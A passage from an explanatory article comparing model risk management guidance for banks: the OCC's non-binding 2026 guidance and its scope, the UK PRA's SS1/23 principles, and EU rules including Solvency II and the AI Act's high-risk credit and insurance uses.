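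It also advises banks to look at the risk from all their models together, including assumptions that several models share. For example, an error in the assumed life of deposits can affect a bank's estimates of income, interest-rate risk and liquidity at the same time.

The new guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from the regulator of national banks, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would have included Silicon Valley Bank.

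The guidance covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents. In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of both. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank that switches from a boosted-tree model to a simple rule in a crisis could therefore move the decision outside the guidance. Wang designed the four checks for credit models around the 2011 guidance, but they still serve a purpose because the new text also expects banks to monitor and investigate.

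In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its own principles in a statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Unlike the American guidance, the statement calls for banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these don't count as models. British banks must also carry out reverse stress tests, a requirement introduced in the years after the 2008 crisis.

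The European Union has no single equivalent, and the rules depend on what a model is for. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own credit models to calculate capital requirements and to make material changes to them, which can slow retraining. Separate guidelines on interest-rate risk cover deposit models and contain the five-year cap on average maturity. Insurers must follow Solvency II's requirements for assumptions about customers. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not forecasting deposit withdrawals, surrenders or fund redemptions. The Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go into use.
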